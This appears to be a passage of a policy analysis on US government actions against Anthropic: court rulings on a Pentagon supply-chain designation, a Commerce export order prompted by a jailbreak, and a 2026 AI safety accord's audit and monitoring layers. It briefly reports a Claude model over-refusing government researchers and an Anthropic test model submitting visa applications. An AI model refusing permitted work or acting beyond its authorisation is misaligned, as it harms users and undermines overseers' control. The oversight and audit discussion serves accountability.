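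- Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any.
- His notices to congressional committees also left out that discussion, although the law requires it.
- The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

The timing made these omissions look worse. Michael wrote his memo on the Monday after Hegseth's Friday post, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On Wednesday, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that he had just called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext.

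Lin relied heavily on the government's own words in her free speech analysis. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his post, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had violated due process by not giving Anthropic a chance to respond before it acted.

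Lin's ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude, and agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. She rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers because its arguments were not developed enough. She found that nine agencies, including GSA, Treasury and the Pentagon, had issued unlawful orders to stop using Anthropic's products. On the same question, she ruled in favor of five others, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions.

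### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington was less receptive, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges appeared skeptical of Anthropic's arguments at the hearing in May.

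Meanwhile, the Pentagon reconsidered its decision and confirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its position (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined it with the first.

On 25 September the same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority's central argument concerned the verb "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group for computer and communications companies, explains that the majority took it to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without bad intent. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply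 Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the judges accepted the company's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions.

The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its limits because they considered different mechanisms. Lin described the usage policy, which the company can't enforce technically because it can't see what the Pentagon does with the model. Katsas was concerned with training. A model that has learned to refuse a task will refuse it on a classified network without any contact with its developer. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority feared a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it.

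This is a real problem for military users and the more serious of the government's two technical concerns, but the evidence for it was weaker. The majority cited a case in which Claude had refused requests from government researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's ruling, those researchers were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a particular overseas operation, but Lin found that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it. Testing could have shown how often Claude Gov refused military tasks, and the department already tested each version before deploying it.

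The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of taking the less intrusive step of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the judges also doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic much, since its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. Lin had given little weight to the company's growth because most of it came after her injunction.

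The courts differed most clearly over the skipped procedures. FASCSA normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon's failure to follow these steps was harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision, and that a chance to respond afterward was enough given the urgency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. Lin had rejected a similar argument about section 3252, reasoning that an official committed to a decision might still change his mind when he learns more. Lin's rule is better because the D.C. Circuit's approach gives a company's right to respond less value when the official is more determined.

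The majority also found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. The sequence of events partly supports this. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened the designation because Anthropic would not accept a contract term. The Pentagon had also tolerated the company's advocacy for years. But the press had covered the dispute since January, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's behavior in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. Anthropic's rejection of the contract term was probably the main cause, but the finding that its speech played no part is much harder to accept.

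In her dissent, Henderson argued that the statute's phrase "or otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of the same kind. Under a broader reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". National Law Review notes that under the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills might also qualify as a risk, because it can "deny" the government the use of a product.

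The statute's wording alone could support the majority's reading, and Congress chose broader language in 2018 than in 2010. But that reading removes most of the meaning from "supply chain risk", since every software company controls how its product works. The main remaining limit is that an exclusion must be necessary for national security, and the same court defers heavily to the government on that question.

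### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists Anthropic's four arguments: the panel wrongly extended a law about hostile foreign actors to every contractor, let the Pentagon skip the required notice, departed from the court's earlier due process decisions, and ignored evidence of retaliation.

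Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported a rehearing (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it. On 18 November the government told the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to believe, because the ruling lets the head of any agency exclude a supplier without showing bad intent.

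Courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the odds are better than usual because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The court had not announced a decision when that article appeared on 20 November.

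For now, the FASCSA exclusion stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. Lin's ruling currently blocks the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and enforcement of the president's order, so civilian agencies can buy Claude.

### An example: one company, two contracts

Suppose a company maintains logistics software for the Army and runs a help desk for the Department of Labor. Its programmers and its help desk staff both use Claude.

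| Where the company uses Claude | Likely position under the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Labor's help desk | Allowed, unless Labor's own contract says otherwise |
| Army software, before any written direction | Probably allowed |
| Army software, after the contracting officer applies the exclusion | Prohibited for the company and for subcontractors on that work |
| A payroll tool for all its staff | Unclear |
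| Work for private customers | Allowed |

The Army contract is the difficult one. According to Mondaq, contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The officer can do so by applying a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which prohibits excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". The clause would cover Claude inside the delivered software, and probably also a programmer's use of Claude to write it. The government told the California court that section 3252 did not cover using Claude to write the software, so the FASCSA exclusion may affect more of the company's daily work than section 3252 would.

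Before bidding on another Pentagon contract that includes the rules, the company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it would use an excluded product. It should keep records showing that the Labor team's use of Claude is separate from the Army work. The payroll tool is harder to classify because it supports the Army work only indirectly.

The Pentagon has made the rules harder to follow. As of 19 October, it had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) calls that step necessary for applying the exclusion broadly. Steptoe adds that the Pentagon has suggested banning Anthropic's products from certain systems even when nobody uses them for a contract, which may exceed its authority. With the rules this unclear, the contractor might reasonably stop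 using Claude everywhere. Anthropic would then lose the Labor Department work too, although no law requires the contractor to drop Claude there.

### The Federal Acquisition Security Council

FASCSA provides another way to exclude a supplier. The law created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, through which agencies share information about risky suppliers and agree on how to respond. A senior OMB official chairs the council, and the other members come from GSA, Homeland Security, Defense, Justice, Commerce and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

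The council can recommend that agencies stop buying from a supplier or remove its products. It must first notify the supplier, which gets 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides whether to issue an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense decides for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies. OMB can shape a recommendation through the council's chair, but it can't issue the order.

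The council appears to have played no part in the Anthropic case. Hegseth used section 4713, which lets an agency head exclude a supplier from the agency's own purchases without a recommendation from the council. The officials Lin's ruling names as preparing the designation all worked at the Pentagon.

A referral to the council would have taken longer but would probably have produced a better decision. Anthropic would have had a month to explain that it can't switch off a deployed model. Officials from departments that used Claude without trouble would have seen the evidence, and OMB would have run the process.

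### The export order of 12 June

Exclusion laws affect what the government and its contractors buy. Export controls can stop a developer from selling to anyone abroad, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them far more broadly than that.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public earlier that week. Because a company with hundreds of millions of users can't quickly find out who is an American citizen, Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying.

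The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. This one supposedly let people use Fable 5 to find flaws in software. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported the company's reply, which made several points:

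- Officials had given only verbal evidence.
- The jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it worked for some requests and did not switch off the safeguards generally.
- Rival companies' models could find similar minor bugs.
- The same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

The last point is plausible, since researchers regularly find jailbreaks in all the leading models. But a jailbreak matters more when the model is better at hacking, and Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for this reason. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order. Two days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, but it objected that this order did not follow fair and fact-based rules.

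The legal basis is also uncertain. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can use that law to send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a license for a particular activity. Commerce has often sent such letters about chip exports to China. Just Security describes the power as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, which is an odd fit for a concern about software bugs. It also calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

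Export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. It is much less clear whether someone who types questions into a chatbot receives the technology, because the model's weights never leave the developer's servers, and no court has ruled on the question. Just Security also notes that the order singled out one company without explaining why, which led some people to suspect a link to the Pentagon dispute.

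Anthropic would have had a harder time challenging this order than the supply chain designation. Several of its successful claims in California relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control decisions from that review. The company could still have raised constitutional claims, but a lawsuit would have taken months while its best products were off the market.

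It negotiated instead. Commerce began restoring access in late June, after Anthropic adopted unspecified safeguards and committed to work with the government on its releases. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic fixed the jailbreak or officials decided it mattered less than they had thought.

### What this does to bargaining

Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the threat of exclusion. It had a large commercial business, strong demand for its models and a founding purpose that its leaders said the Pentagon's term would betray. A smaller company that depends on defense contracts would probably have given in. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it at least half of its defense-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival model for a non-military contract with the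 Food and Drug Administration.

CCIA argues that the D.C. Circuit has turned a defense against foreign spies into a procurement tool that could coerce suppliers. Some suppliers will accept whatever terms the Pentagon wants. Others may avoid defense work, or keep quiet about their models' weaknesses in case officials treat a warning as disloyalty. Keeping quiet would be the worst response for security, because Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about what Claude can't do reliably.

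The government's threats are also less convincing when it needs the product. Officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic at the White House within seven weeks of the designation. A developer with a model that nobody else can match may conclude that it can refuse a term, survive the penalty and resume negotiations.

Export controls put more pressure on a developer than exclusion does. The June order threatened Anthropic's sales to all customers, took effect the same day and ended with a promise to cooperate on future releases. Other developers saw a rival's product become unavailable overnight, which gave them good reason to consult officials before a launch. Less than a month later, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although it is impossible to say how much the order influenced that decision.

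Anthropic says it had worked with the government on safety before releasing Fable 5, but this did not protect it. If officials can withdraw a model over a jailbreak without publishing a standard, a developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model has a reason to tell them as little as possible. Commerce could reduce that incentive by stating how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn and giving developers a short time to fix it first.

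OMB can't control Commerce's export decisions or the Pentagon's exclusions. It could probably tell civilian agencies to bring a case to the council before using section 4713 on their own, so that the supplier gets a hearing outside the agency it has a dispute with.

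## The September 2026 accord with AI companies and its audits

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic's chief executive signed it with President Trump four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the six company signatories: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

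Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list of signatories, although agencies can get OpenAI's models through both companies' government clouds. An agency might therefore use a signatory's model on the servers of a company that has made no commitments under the accord.

### What the companies promised

The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates.

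| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; make sure models do not hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
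| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The first layer applies during training as well as after release, so it covers a period that pre-launch government testing mostly misses. Good internal monitoring might have caught the early signs of July's Hugging Face breach. The accord also directly addresses dangerous abilities, which OMB's memoranda barely cover.

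The auditor checks only whether a company's security controls operate as intended. If a company intends to look for hacking attempts once a month, and does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended. Minimum standards could fix this by requiring more frequent checks, but companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. Board committees are meant to review compliance by the same date the standards are due, so they may have little material to review if they meet on time.

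Auditors report to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The accord does not give the government or customers a right to see the reports.

### Who sets the standards

So far, the companies set the accord's standards themselves. They agreed to meet regularly to do this and to establish best practices, and the White House's December statement describes the minimum standards as a commitment by the signatories. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The lawsuits could discourage the companies from agreeing on any standard that would delay a release, as a strict safety standard sometimes would.

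On the government's side is the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Four officials lead it:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

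They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. None of these officials works at OMB, and the federal CIO is not among them. OMB may be advising the group privately, but it has no announced role in the accord.

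The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' minimum standards are due. The companies may therefore settle on those standards before the government finishes its own risk assessment.

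Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the accord. Clayton was later chosen to fill Cairncross's post temporarily, so the group may now have only one leader.

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is responsible for a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action."

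This system could fill a gap for civilian agencies, because GSA's contract clause requires reports only of incidents that may affect government data. But officials have not said whether agency CIOs would receive the warnings. Anthropic would also have little reason to be candid, because it would be reporting its failures to a system built by the official who wrote the memo calling the company a supply chain risk.

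### What "morally binding" means in law

The accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". It is not a statute or a regulation, and it does not promise the government any product or service in return for payment. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's more accurate description, "nonbinding". Neither Crowell & Moring nor Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) identifies a penalty for breaking a promise. If OpenAI hired its auditor in March instead of December, an agency could not end a contract for that reason alone.

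Arnold & Porter warns that signatories could still face claims of unfair or deceptive practices under other laws, from regulators or private parties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could also act if a public company broke its commitment in a way that amounted to a material misrepresentation.

If Meta told customers that an outside auditor had checked its models when it had never hired one, that would be a fairly clear false statement. Proving that a company's internal controls were not "robust" would be much harder. The December dates make some promises specific enough to check, but the dates come from a White House statement, so a plaintiff would probably also need to show what the company itself had told customers or investors.

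The FTC under Ferguson could bring a deception case under its existing powers. However, El Cronista found in early October that nothing released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

The companies also have to consider informal pressure. After Commerce's June order against Anthropic, they can't assume that ignoring the White House would have no consequences. This pressure probably gives the accord more force than its wording does. Because it is informal, though, companies can't predict what would happen if they missed a deadline.

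### Agreement instead of regulation

The administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Its main worry is that rules would slow innovation. Vance praised this approach on the day of the signing, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", and has ruled out federal AI regulation even though some industry leaders have asked for it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms of the day as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

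Clayton, a former SEC chairman, compares AI with finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve developed risk models with the industry. The comparison supports asking AI companies for advice on technical standards. But those regulators can also inspect and punish financial firms, and the accord gives the task force no such power.

The best argument for the accord is its speed. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing. OMB's 2025 buying rules took much longer to get into GSA's standard clause. The accord also covers a developer's commercial models and internal work, which contract terms often don't cover.

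President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. Crowell & Moring notes that models have since become much more powerful, and that concern about their risks has helped prompt state laws on transparency and incident reporting. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Many developers also had internal safety teams before September, so the second layer may change little. The outside audits and board committees are more likely to make a difference.

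Critics want to know what the auditors will be able to see. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, told MeriTalk that auditors need records of the data used in training, how models changed over time and what the models did after deployment. His company has a commercial interest in record-keeping, but the argument is sound. An auditor who sees only a final test score can't tell whether the developer ran the test once or kept the best of ten runs.

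The auditors' independence is also a problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company hires its own auditor, which may want to be hired again. Auditors of public companies' accounts face the same conflict, but they must follow legal rules on independence, and a regulator inspects their work. Under the accord, the only assurance that an AI auditor is independent is the company's promise.

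The accord provides no further step if an auditor finds a serious flaw and the board committee decides to release the model anyway. Congress could add one. Its pending FRONTIER Act includes independent third-party evaluation, and the signatories accept that "over time" it may make sense to put their commitments into law. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that lawmakers need to see the administration's secret testing framework while they work on such rules.

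### Whether buying depends on the accord

Federal AI purchases do not appear to depend on the accord. OMB has not announced a memorandum that would impose such a condition, and no agency seems to have adopted one on its own. GSA issued its current AI clause the day before the accord was signed, and the Pentagon's October templates deal with political bias. In November, Arnold & Porter discussed procurement terms as a possible later step.

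The executive orders that Trump signed the same day affect contractors more directly. One, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new official documents. It does not change existing contracts or the legal definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* expects the new term to appear in solicitations, so a vendor that searches only for "AI" could miss a solicitation.

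The other order created America.gov, a website where people will be able to reach federal services through an AI chatbot. GSA runs it in coordination with OMB, according to The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. Crowell & Moring advises bidders to prepare for the program's zero data retention policy. The accord lacks concrete security conditions of this kind.

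OMB could fairly easily make the audits a condition of purchase by telling agencies to ask developers of the most capable models for a summary of their latest audit and a list of unresolved findings. This would be better than requiring developers to have signed the accord. A signature requirement would exclude Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers even if their controls were excellent, and it would not show whether a signatory had kept its promises.

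### What an audit would tell an agency

Suppose the Department of Labor gets its benefits chatbot from a reseller, and the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. A good audit of OpenAI would be useful evidence that the company notices when one of its models tries to break into a computer system. It would provide little evidence about the reseller's instructions and filters, or about which department files the chatbot can open. An audit finished in January might not cover a model that OpenAI adds to the service in March.

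The reseller probably doesn't need an audit of its own. The signatories call on "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" to adopt the four layers. Crowell & Moring suggests this could include the much larger number of companies that deploy models, but the phrase more naturally describes companies that both train and deploy them.

Gary Barlet of Illumio, a cybersecurity company, told MeriTalk that discussions of AI governance focus too much on the models. He said agencies also need to know where they use AI, what it can access and how to contain a failure. Barlet has a commercial interest in this argument because Illumio sells that kind of product. But agencies would still have to examine their own systems, because an audit of the developer would not answer those questions.

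It also has to protect the evidence. Wright warned that an agency could lose both an AI system and its audit trail if an attacker can encrypt or alter the system's logs. He recommended locked-down copies and tested recovery procedures. For the benefits chatbot, the department would need to keep a copy of the logs that neither the reseller nor the chatbot can change.
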